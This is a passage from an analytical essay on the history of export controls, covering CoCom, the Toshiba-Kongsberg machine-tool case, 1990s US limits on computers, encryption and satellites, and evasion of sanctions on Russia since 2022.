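- about a third covered goods that exporters could send even to the Soviet bloc without CoCom's prior approval;
- only about 13 percent covered goods sensitive enough to need an individual licence for every country.

The Commerce Department received 122,606 applications in 1985. If the sample was typical, reviewing only the most sensitive group would have cut the number to about 16,000. The panel concluded that the breadth of American controls was making them less effective, partly because licensing officers had too little time for the cases that mattered.

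The panel also found some evidence of non-compliance. Nearly all the applications to re-export American goods came from American companies and their foreign affiliates, so the panel inferred that foreign-owned firms often ignored the licence requirement. This problem came from the reach of American law abroad, since a shorter list would still have left foreign firms under a law that their own governments resented. But Wallerstein and Snyder add that by the mid-1980s other CoCom governments were failing to enforce controls on less advanced items that they no longer considered strategic. In that case, the breadth of the list seems to have weakened compliance.

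Another of the panel's sources was material from a Soviet double agent code-named Farewell, who had given French intelligence lists of the technology Moscow wanted. By the Soviets' own estimates, about 70 percent of the items they targeted and obtained in the West were under some form of export control. The controls therefore covered much of what Soviet buyers wanted but did not keep it from them. Spies stole a large share of the technology, which export licensing cannot prevent, so the figure does not show how much a different list would have helped. The panel also believed that controls had slowed Soviet purchases and raised their price.

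In a survey of 170 American exporters, 52 percent told the panel they had lost sales in the previous year, mainly because of the controls. A consultant to the panel put the total cost to the American economy in 1985 at about $9.3 billion. On the benefits, the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported Pentagon estimates that access to the forbidden technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would need $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion in extra defence spending to match the resulting advantage. The cost and benefit estimates both cover the controls as a whole, so they don't show what the United States would have lost by dropping the least sensitive items.

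The panel thought narrower controls would have lost little of the benefit, because most of it came from a small range of goods, such as very fast computers and equipment for making dense semiconductors. It recommended a shorter CoCom list, from which less important items would drop automatically after four years unless members justified keeping them. It also wanted more countries to apply the controls. Like Bucy's group, it favoured controlling a narrow range of items, with wide cooperation over where they could be sent.

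Richard Perle, who had led the Pentagon's effort to tighten controls, thought such reforms were reckless. The Multinational Monitor (1987) quoted him as fearing that "commercial greed" threatened six years of hard work. He had a serious argument, since ordinary industrial goods can help an army. The Soviet Union had supported its invasion of Afghanistan with trucks from its Kama River factory, which Western companies built. A list limited to the most advanced technology might well have allowed that factory.

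### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Two months after the National Academies panel published its report, news broke of a sale that would have been illegal even under a shorter control list. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union eight giant milling machines suitable for shaping submarine propellers. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and so harder to find. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied computer controls for the machines.

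CoCom barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. Toshiba's first four machines could move along nine at once, and each was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they were simpler, two-axis machines for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for the simpler machines. Both governments approved the exports. Toshiba Machine later disguised four more five-axis machines as drilling equipment.

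Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* describes a law firm's inquiry for Toshiba, which found that Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet request in the mid-1970s and that a French rival had apparently taken the order. When Soviet buyers returned a few years later, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to do whatever it took to get the business. Engineers showed the visitors the machines' simple functions during working hours and their full capabilities after the plant had emptied.

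Official checks did not uncover the scheme. Accounts differ on whether an aggrieved employee of a Japanese trading company reported it or the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The trade ministry's first inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same story, while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The truth came out only after the press learned of the allegations in March 1987 and police questioned the staff.

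Japan then banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. The eight machines had sold for about $28 million. Even if all of that had been profit, the deal would have been worthwhile only if the executives thought their chance of getting caught was below about 28 percent. They probably thought it was much lower, and they could not have known how severe the penalty would be. A Japanese court also convicted the company and two of its executives, while Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

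Norwegian police soon found that the problem was bigger than one sale. They concluded that firms in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Much of the equipment went to military plants. Of the countries involved, only West Germany had answered Norway's requests for help, and officials at Norway's own trade ministry had destroyed important records.

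It is unclear how much the Toshiba sale helped the Soviet navy. Estimates of the cost to the United States ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the machines arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

The case is awkward for advocates of narrow controls. A computer-controlled machine for making submarine propellers is the kind of keystone equipment that Bucy's task force wanted to protect, and any sensible short list would have included it. Licensing officers saw an application and believed false papers; they did not overlook it among trivial applications. A shorter list might have given them time to inspect the machines, but it would also have made more similar machines legal to export, giving the company more ways to misdescribe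 what it was selling. The Bucy report anticipated part of the problem when it warned officials not to rely on a buyer's promise that manufacturing equipment was for civilian use.

A broader list would not have helped much, since the machines were already on it. Better inspection and heavier expected penalties were more promising. Japan and Norway strengthened their export laws and enforcement, and in 1988 Congress passed a law creating sanctions for companies that broke CoCom rules. The law also removed some licence requirements for trade with CoCom countries and called for a shorter control list. But the scandal helped the hardliners politically. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Wallerstein and Snyder judge that the affair ended any serious chance of liberalisation under Reagan.

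### Separating short lists from détente and the Soviet collapse

In 1990, as the Soviet bloc was falling apart, CoCom's members finally agreed to replace the dual-use list with a much shorter "core list", which they adopted in 1991. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) welcomed the 1990 review but warned that the American system for drawing up lists still had basic faults, including no real limit on how many items defence and intelligence officials could add.

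The core list came close to what the reformers had wanted, but it cannot show whether they were right about compliance. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December, and CoCom disbanded on 31 March 1994. If firms cheated less in those years, the most likely reason is that the adversary was gone and many of its successor states wanted better relations with the West.

The cuts of the 1950s have a similar problem, because they followed the Korean armistice and the fall in American aid. Calmer relations made allies less willing to restrict trade, whatever was on the list. The 1970s allow a partial check, because détente deepened while the list stayed almost the same length, and the controls became looser in practice. The value of the exceptions that CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. Some of the increase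 reflects growing trade and a boom in computers, which made up 63 percent of the 1977 total. Still, it shows that the severity of an embargo can change considerably while the number of items barely changes.

Comparing different goods within the same period is more informative, because détente affects them all. In the late 1970s, allied officials accepted controls on weapons but disputed those on civilian technology. In the mid-1980s, when relations with Moscow were much worse, allied governments still neglected the less advanced items on the list. Both patterns suggest that governments enforce a control better when they agree that the item is dangerous. They do not show that companies are less likely to smuggle such items, and the case of the milling machines suggests otherwise.

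The political scientist Michael Mastanduno reached a broadly compatible view in *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of CoCom. He distinguished economic warfare, which aims to weaken an adversary's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of military value. Western European governments cooperated more dependably in a strategic embargo than in economic warfare, which they joined reluctantly. Mastanduno also emphasized American leadership, and argued that Washington weakened the embargo in the 1970s by failing to set an example. About half of the exceptions that CoCom approved from 1971 to 1975 were for American exports, which supports his argument.

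## American controls on computers, encryption and satellites in the 1990s

In 1996 CoCom's former members and other governments set up a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members shared information about exports of arms and dual-use goods but could not veto each other's sales. The United States kept its own strict controls on powerful computers, encryption software and communications satellites, all markets in which American firms were strong. Each control covered many more sales than the few that worried officials, and the government later narrowed all three.

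### Computers and a limit that kept moving

American officials feared that other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, especially if a treaty stopped them from testing the weapons. They rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, an earlier measure similar to the TPP figure that BIS now uses for AI chips. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers with different limits, much as the Biden administration did for AI chips in 2025. The details come from *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

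| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, or 2,000 for military and weapons-related ones |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost always, and officials nearly always refused |

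These limits were looser than the old ones. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for such computers in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997, while recorded exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330. Most of the machines went to allies, but exporters now had to decide whether a buyer in Russia or China was civilian, and some officials and industry representatives thought companies lacked the information to do so.

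The government then raised the tier 3 limit five times in six years.

| Change announced | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials based these limits on the computers that manufacturers expected to sell soon. In August 2000, they set the limit slightly above 26,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer with that rating to be on wide sale by early 2001. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected that officials had followed the market without asking what a rival could do with the machines. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and 47 of them used machines between the old limit and the new one. The president's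 report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications and did not assess how any of them would affect American security.

But officials had a reason to keep raising the limit. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Under the 1996 limit, selling an ordinary office computer to a civilian in Russia might have required an American licence.

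In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that better separated specially ordered supercomputers from ordinary commercial systems. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined 29 computers that Commerce had licensed, with extensive conditions, since the 2002 change. Under the new limit, 28 of them no longer needed a licence. The control now covered a very narrow range of computers, but GAO still could not find a documented reason for the limit officials had chosen.

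### Linking small computers into large ones

A buyer who could not get one fast computer could connect many slow ones. This technique, called clustering, splits a calculation among machines that work at the same time. GAO rated a personal computer of 1998 at about 408 MTOPS, so the ratings of 18 of them add up to more than the 7,000 MTOPS limit. A real cluster does less useful work than that total because its machines spend time waiting for data from one another.

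In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the president announced the following year. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". One computer centre in India advertised its own cluster design even though the centre was on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

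Supercomputers still had advantages over clusters. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand and move data between the machines and their storage. A control that denied a laboratory a complete commercial system could therefore still make its work somewhat harder.

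Buyers could lawfully get around the limit by clustering computers, as long as each component was free to export. A limit low enough to stop this would have required the government to license ordinary computers and processors, which manufacturers expected to make in the tens of thousands a month. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines could not keep high computing power from countries of concern. A Commerce advisory committee had examined three other ways to measure a computer, and none would have solved the problem.

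### Sales to Russian nuclear laboratories

In 1996 IBM's Russian subsidiary sold computers to Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reproduces the Justice Department's account. IBM first asked for permission to export a single large computer from Germany, but the German government refused in May 1996. That month the subsidiary began negotiating to sell a network of smaller machines to Ofort, a Russian affiliate of the laboratory's purchasing agent. It also arranged for laboratory employees to see a similar network in Japan.

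In September the subsidiary sold Ofort 16 computers, two high-speed switches and related equipment for about $1.5 million, knowing they were for Arzamas-16. IBM sent the machines to a freight company in the Netherlands, and trucks took them to the laboratory in early October. Later that month the Commerce Department told IBM it would not approve the original application. An IBM employee helped install the network anyway, and another computer worth about $600,000 followed.

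This was smuggling through an intermediary. The laboratory, refused one large computer, also linked small ones together instead. Selling it the small ones would have been lawful if the seller had not known what kind of work the laboratory did. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid nearly $8.7 million, about four times the value of the equipment.

A second laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, bought four computers from the American company Silicon Graphics for $650,000. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) reports that the company accepted a statement that the laboratory would use the computers to model radioactive water pollution. The company also checked that the laboratory was not on the government's list of denied parties, but it did not apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security later announced that Silicon Graphics had pleaded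 guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and a $182,000 civil penalty.

The four machines together were rated at a little over 4,400 MTOPS, so each was probably well below the 2,000 limit. The sale was illegal because of the customer and its work. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that, at about the same time, the government refused to let Hewlett-Packard and IBM fill orders for similar computers from the same laboratory. Silicon Graphics made its sale without asking the government. A lower speed limit would have forced it to apply for a licence, but so would a published list that named the laboratory, while burdening other exporters much less. Neither measure would have done much to stop IBM's subsidiary, which went ahead although IBM had already applied for a licence to supply the same laboratory.

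The sales became public in January 1997, when Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Russia's atomic energy ministry, boasted about his ministry's purchases at a press conference. Russia claimed that American negotiators had promised it supercomputers in return for signing the nuclear test ban treaty, which American officials denied. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports that in 1999 the two governments agreed to move the 16 IBM computers to a civilian centre.

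Congress responded in November 1997 by broadening the checks. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department about every planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. American officials also had to inspect every such computer after delivery. In fiscal year 1998 exporters shipped 390 machines that needed a visit, and inspectors completed 104 visits, or 27 percent, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. All 104 had favourable results, but a visit mainly confirmed where a computer was, and officials from the weapons laboratories said that an owner could easily hide what the computer was being used for. China allowed no inspections until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998.

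These cases are too few to show whether evasion rose or fell as the limits went up. Both sales came soon after the 1996 loosening, which left more to the exporter's judgement. But when GAO asked agencies whether countries of concern had secretly upgraded computers bought below the limit, the agencies offered no evidence that any had.

### Foreign availability as a reason to drop a control

Exporters often argue that a control is useless if the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. American law calls this "foreign availability". Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a good has foreign availability if foreign sources will supply it to the controlled country without restriction, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the American control is ineffective.

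Computers in the 1990s probably failed this test. In a second report of September 1998, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Japan and Germany made competing machines but had similar controls, and only one German firm reported sales to tier 3 countries. American exporters could not name any sale they had lost to a foreign rival in those countries.

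The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept. It was more concerned that American computers had become too common to track. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University had argued this in a 1995 study for the government. They said a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it went on open sale, because owners began replacing their machines and manufacturers lost track of the old ones. GAO pointed out that the study gave no figures for how many computers leaked or what it would cost to stop the leaks.

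Foreign competition and resale need different remedies. If foreign firms are selling a rival country the same product, the United States can ask their governments to join the control. Such an agreement does much less to control second-hand American computers whose owners nobody can identify. The allies were also a weak point for resale, since foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce American re-export rules on computers that had left the United States without a licence.

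The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that the United States helped to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. A government that relaxes a control whenever products become common abroad may thus be responding partly to its own earlier decisions. Controls that are too strict can also create foreign competitors, as later happened with satellites.

### Encryption and the trouble with copying

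Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, which a determined government could search, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition. Late that year the Clinton administration moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Companies could then export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted plans to build in "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to obtain the key. The control applied to sales to banks in allied countries as well as to hostile armies, so it was broad by both destination and buyer.

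Foreign companies did not have to follow these limits, so they broke no American law by selling their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) surveyed products from outside the United States for George Washington University and found that development was spreading to more countries and growing quickly in products for email and private networks. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Henry Wolfe, a computer security lecturer in New Zealand, argued that the controls were futile because strong products were readily available overseas. This was a commercial form of defection, in which foreign suppliers took business that American firms had to refuse.

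American programmers could lawfully export encryption code by printing it in books. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption source code, the human-readable text of a program, but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a popular email encryption program, later published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and built a working copy. Sending the program abroad electronically without a licence was evasion under the government's rules. Prosecutors investigated PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, after copies of an early version spread overseas, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

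Lawsuits challenged the government's power to enforce those rules against source code. A federal court rejected Karn's challenge in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, won in May 1999, when a panel of appeals judges ruled that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained his speech. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In April 2000, after the government had changed its rules, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

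Even without these lawsuits, border controls would work poorly on software. Suppose 10,000 people have a controlled computer and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of smuggling it abroad in a given year. The rival will get about ten computers. If the same people have a controlled program, about ten copies will leave, but the rival needs only one, because it can be copied for everyone else. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Nothing goes missing, because the sender keeps the original, and customs officers have no package to open. Officials also cannot recover a program by seizing one copy. The same problem arises with AI model weights, although far fewer people may have access to them.

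In 1999 several committees of Congress approved bills to loosen the encryption controls, while the House armed services and intelligence committees backed much more restrictive versions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 2000 the administration loosened the controls without legislation. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review, and programmers could post public source code online if they notified the government. This reduced violations, largely because it legalized exports that had previously been prohibited.

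### Satellites without American parts

In 1999 Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the munitions list, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The change followed accusations that American companies, while investigating failed satellite launches, had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets. China was the main worry, but the new rule also applied to exports to close allies.

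Once a satellite is on the munitions list, every component down to "a simple screw" becomes a munition, according to *Export Rules Under Fire*. A European manufacturer that used American components needed American permission to send the finished satellite to China for launch, and was unlikely to get it.

The French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the practice. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) describes one that Thales was building without American parts for the Indonesian operator Indosat so that a Chinese Long March rocket could launch it. Chinese launches could save customers a good deal of money. China's bid to launch a satellite for the European operator Eutelsat was as much as 40 percent below its Western competitors' prices, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*.

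The manufacturers responded by defecting, selling satellites that American firms could not. An operator that wanted a cheap Chinese launch could lawfully get around the controls by buying one of these satellites, provided it really contained no controlled American parts. American parts makers also lost sales. An executive at Com Dev, a Canadian supplier of satellite equipment, told Via Satellite that the company used to buy a lot of American material but had cut back because of licensing delays.

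Estimates of how much business American companies lost as a result vary widely. *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses a report in which the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996 to 1998 to 41 percent in 2002 to 2005. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, claimed a much steeper fall, from 75 percent of sales in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Satellite makers receive few, expensive orders, so comparing single years can exaggerate a trend, and the multi-year averages are probably more reliable.

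The figures for lost revenue are even further apart. Issue Number One reports that the association's members said the rules cost them $20.8 billion a year. The Space Review, drawing partly on conversations with satellite executives, estimated that manufacturers lost $2.5 billion to $6 billion in total from 1999 to the mid-2000s. The estimates may cover different parts of the industry, and both rely at least partly on information from companies that wanted looser rules.

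The cause is also disputed. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, which is consistent with customers avoiding American rules. But The Space Review also noted a major downturn during this period, and European firms might have gained market share anyway. The Indosat order is better evidence than the market shares because it connects the choice of parts directly to the restriction.

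Congress asked the Defense and State departments to study the risks of returning satellites to the Commerce Department's list. Their final report, released in April 2012, found that most communications satellites and some less capable observation satellites could leave the munitions list, according to Law360's *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012). Because these departments were responsible for protecting military technology, their conclusion is stronger evidence than the industry's complaints. Congress then gave the president authority to make the change, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce list.

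The reform narrowed the control to fewer items and made sales to allies easier, but Congress kept the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there. A customer who wanted to use a Chinese rocket therefore still had a reason to avoid American parts. Keeping the broad rule would have done little more to hurt China's launch business, which had already put fifteen commercial satellites into orbit between 2002 and late 2008.

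### Did the controls buy time?

A control that eventually fails can still be worthwhile if it delays a rival for long enough. Delay was an explicit aim of the encryption policy. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported that the controls were meant to slow the spread of strong encryption and give the government influence over commercial products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would become less able to intercept communications in the long run. Whether the policy worked depends on how many people used strong encryption, so its sale in Germany does not settle the question.

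The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption. The campaign opposed the controls, so it had reason to stress their harm. Its claim is hard to reconcile with Wolfe's view that the controls were futile, but both could be partly right. A careful criminal could find a strong foreign program, while most people used whatever came with their American software. In that case, the controls mainly delayed the use of strong encryption by people who were not trying very hard to hide anything, though some of them may still have interested an intelligence agency. There is no public measure of what the agencies learned as a result.

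The evidence that rivals lacked the controlled technology is better for computers. In 1998 GAO reported that observers thought Russia was three to ten years behind the West, and an Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. China's fastest confirmed machine reached about 2,500 MTOPS. Russian officials said the IBM system at Arzamas-16 was ten times as powerful as any they had used before, which suggests the laboratory had found nothing comparable elsewhere. An Energy Department study that year concluded that China's nuclear weapons programme in particular could benefit from fast computers, especially under a test ban.

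Export controls were only one reason for the gap, as Russia's computer industry also suffered from economic problems and a lack of customers. Not every weapons programme needed fast computers. The Energy Department thought personal computers were adequate for a new nuclear state's first simple designs, and McLoughlin and Fergusson note that realistic simulations depend on data from nuclear tests, which few countries have.

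The delay was also short for civilian buyers. In 1996 a civilian buyer in Russia needed a licence to import a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS, and the IBM system was rated at about 10,000. By July 1999 President Clinton had announced a civilian limit of 12,300, so the control had held back a machine of that speed for about three years.

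## Controls on Russia since 2022

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and other allies restricted exports of a very broad range of goods to Russia. They later focused enforcement on a narrower set, a few dozen types of goods that kept turning up in Russian weapons. Researchers can therefore compare the closely policed goods with other restricted goods during the same war and under the same coalition, which the Cold War records do not allow.

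However, the coalition kept its restrictions on everything outside the short list. The case therefore tests narrow enforcement within a broad ban, and it cannot show what would have happened if the coalition had restricted only the short list.

### A short list inside a long one

Customs services classify goods by six-digit international codes. The French economics institute CEPII (2025) counted restrictions on 2,067 of the 4,646 products exported to Russia, including perfume, cigars and aviation lubricants. In June 2024 BIS extended its licence requirement to another 522 codes, and an EU regulation of April 2026 (EUR-Lex) added restrictions on laboratory glassware and some high-performance lubricants.

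The short list, called the Common High Priority List, began in May 2023, when BIS issued special guidance on nine codes. In July, it published a list of 38 codes that it had drawn up with the EU, Japan and Britain. The version in BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50.

| Tier | Codes | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits, such as processors and memory chips |
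| 2 | 5 | Network equipment, radio navigation equipment, capacitors |
| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, diodes, antennas, cameras |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, gun sights, aircraft parts, navigation instruments |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts |

Tier 1 chips have the highest priority because Russia's guided weapons depend on them, Russia does not make them, and few other countries do. Tier 3.A goods have more suppliers.

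Fifty codes are only about 1 percent of the products CEPII counted, but a single code can cover many goods. According to BIS, the listed codes include both low-technology parts and advanced AI chips under entry 3A090. A customs officer who sees only the code may be unable to tell a cheap microcontroller from an AI processor.

For the nine codes in Tiers 1 and 2, BIS told exporters what information to request from customers before a sale and supplied a sample form for customers to certify, according to JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' articles. BIS and the US Treasury's financial crime unit also asked banks to watch for transactions involving these codes. BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2025) reports that in October 2024 BIS recommended that banks look more closely at suspicious export transactions in general. An American order of December 2023 gave banks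 a strong reason to follow this advice, because it authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled transactions for Russia's military industry. BIS could also put foreign suppliers on its Entity List.

The EU hoped that other governments would use the list too. An EU text reproduced in Respectus' *List of Common High Priority Items* presents the list as an aid for customs agencies in partner countries that do not want traders to use their territory for evasion. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, lobbied important third countries for help, according to EU Reporter's *EU adopts 15th sanctions package against Russia for its continued illegal war* (2024).

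### Goods lost in transit

In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) searched trade records from 2017 to 2023 for evasion. They focused on Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can pass between them with few checks.

Their method combines three comparisons: before and after the restrictions, restricted and unrestricted goods, and exports to the three countries and to the rest of the world. A general boom in Kazakhstan would raise its imports of both kinds of goods, so it would not show up as evasion. The economists found that EU and British exports of restricted goods to the three countries rose roughly 25 to 45 percent more than exports of unrestricted goods. The three countries' exports of restricted goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their other exports.

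Many of the European goods apparently never reached their declared destinations. At first, an exporter could lawfully send goods across Russia to Kazakhstan, and somebody could unload them on the way. Before the war, European export records roughly matched the importing countries' import records. In both 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of goods appeared in the European records but not in the importers'. For one category of engine parts, the share of recorded exports that also appeared as imports fell from 95 percent in 2021 to 17 percent in 2022. Such diversion is cheap because nobody has to haul the goods to Central Asia and back.

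In total, the extra trade through the three countries offset less than 10 percent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the same work, gives the same estimate. But for more than 450 types of product, the extra trade replaced over half of the lost sales. These products included laptops, printers and porcelain tableware, so the evasion extended beyond goods an army needs. This fits the prediction that a broad control gives more people a motive to evade it, but it does not show that the trade in goods such as tableware made chips easier to smuggle.

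The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the ban to industrial goods that June. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the missing trade in dual-use goods then declined relative to unrestricted goods. Closing one route for a limited group of goods seems to have reduced evasion, though the threat of sanctions against middlemen was growing at the same time.

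Banks' checks on their customers may also have limited rerouting, which increased much less for goods that traders usually finance with letters of credit. In a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the seller once documents prove shipment, and the banks on both sides must check who their customers are.

In the same study, Chupilkin and colleagues looked for false classification by tracking unrestricted goods that closely resembled restricted ones. If exporters to Russia had been relabelling widely, recorded exports of these lookalikes should have risen. Instead, they fell more than exports of other unrestricted goods, and the researchers concluded that relabelling was not an important method overall. Fisman and Wei had found much more of it in Chinese tariff records. Some exporters may have stopped selling the lookalikes because they could not be sure whether a product was restricted,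 as Gordon's account of ambiguous sanctions would predict.

### Did the listed goods fall further?

The most direct comparison of priority goods with other restricted goods is *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, by Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola (2024). They studied machinery and electronics exports to Russia between 2018 and 2023 from 26 countries that imposed restrictions and 14 that did not. Their sample included 33 priority codes, 152 other dual-use codes and 213 codes for other restricted technology. For each group, they used two statistical methods to estimate how much exports changed compared with unrestricted goods.

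| Goods | Restricting countries, method A | Restricting countries, method B | Neutral countries, method A | Neutral countries, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | −98% | −87% | +107% | −4% (not significant) |
| Other dual-use | −77% | −54% | +33% | −21% (not significant) |
| Other restricted technology | −74% | −57% | +19% | +56% |

Both methods show that the coalition's direct exports of priority goods fell further than its exports of other restricted goods, but they give different estimates of how far neutral countries filled the gap. Method A uses the logarithm of each trade flow, so doubling a tiny flow counts as much as doubling a large one. Method B gives large flows more weight and handles months with no trade better. The estimates probably differ because many small flows of priority goods grew quickly, while the large flows that carry most of the value grew no faster than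 trade in unrestricted goods.

The raw totals suggest that neutral suppliers replaced only part of the restricted technology Russia lost. The coalition's exports of this technology to Russia fell from about $2.4 billion a month in 2021 to $0.3 billion in 2023, while neutral countries' exports rose from $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion. The combined total fell by 27 percent. For unrestricted technology, the combined total was about $1.4 billion a month in both years.

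It is harder to show that the short list caused the difference. Korhonen and Simola estimated monthly effects for priority and other dual-use goods together. By May 2023, two months before the 38-code list was published, coalition exports of these goods were already about 90 percent lower than the trend in unrestricted goods would imply. Neutral countries' exports were roughly 20 percent above that benchmark in June, a difference that could be due to chance, and at least twice the benchmark from July to December. Supplies from neutral countries therefore did not drop when the list was published. But the estimates do not separate listed from unlisted dual-use goods, and they end in December 2023, the month Washington authorised sanctions on foreign banks.

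Studies that cover only the priority goods disagree about how much Russia still receives. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute and the Yermak-McFaul group of sanctions experts, put imports in the first ten months of 2023 at $8.77 billion, only 10 percent below the pre-sanctions level. *Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, put them at $12.5 billion for the whole of 2023 and concluded that they had essentially recovered. But Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026), also from KSE Institute, found that imports had been down by more than half for an extended period.

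The 2026 figure probably overstates the fall. It relies on exports reported by Russia's trading partners, because the institute lacks comprehensive Russian customs records after 2023. Risinger and colleagues warn that these reports miss a significant amount of trade, especially from China and Hong Kong, and include nothing from the United Arab Emirates. Under-reporting would exaggerate the decline only if it had worsened since the invasion, which it may well have, since traders and governments now risk American sanctions if they admit to selling these goods. The evidence supports a fall in the value of priority imports, which could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half.

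### China, Hong Kong and India

China supplied roughly 25 to 30 percent of Russia's priority goods before the war and now supplies about 75 percent of the reported trade in them. Chinese companies that resell controlled American chips to Russia are breaking the law, though those that sell their own products may not be.

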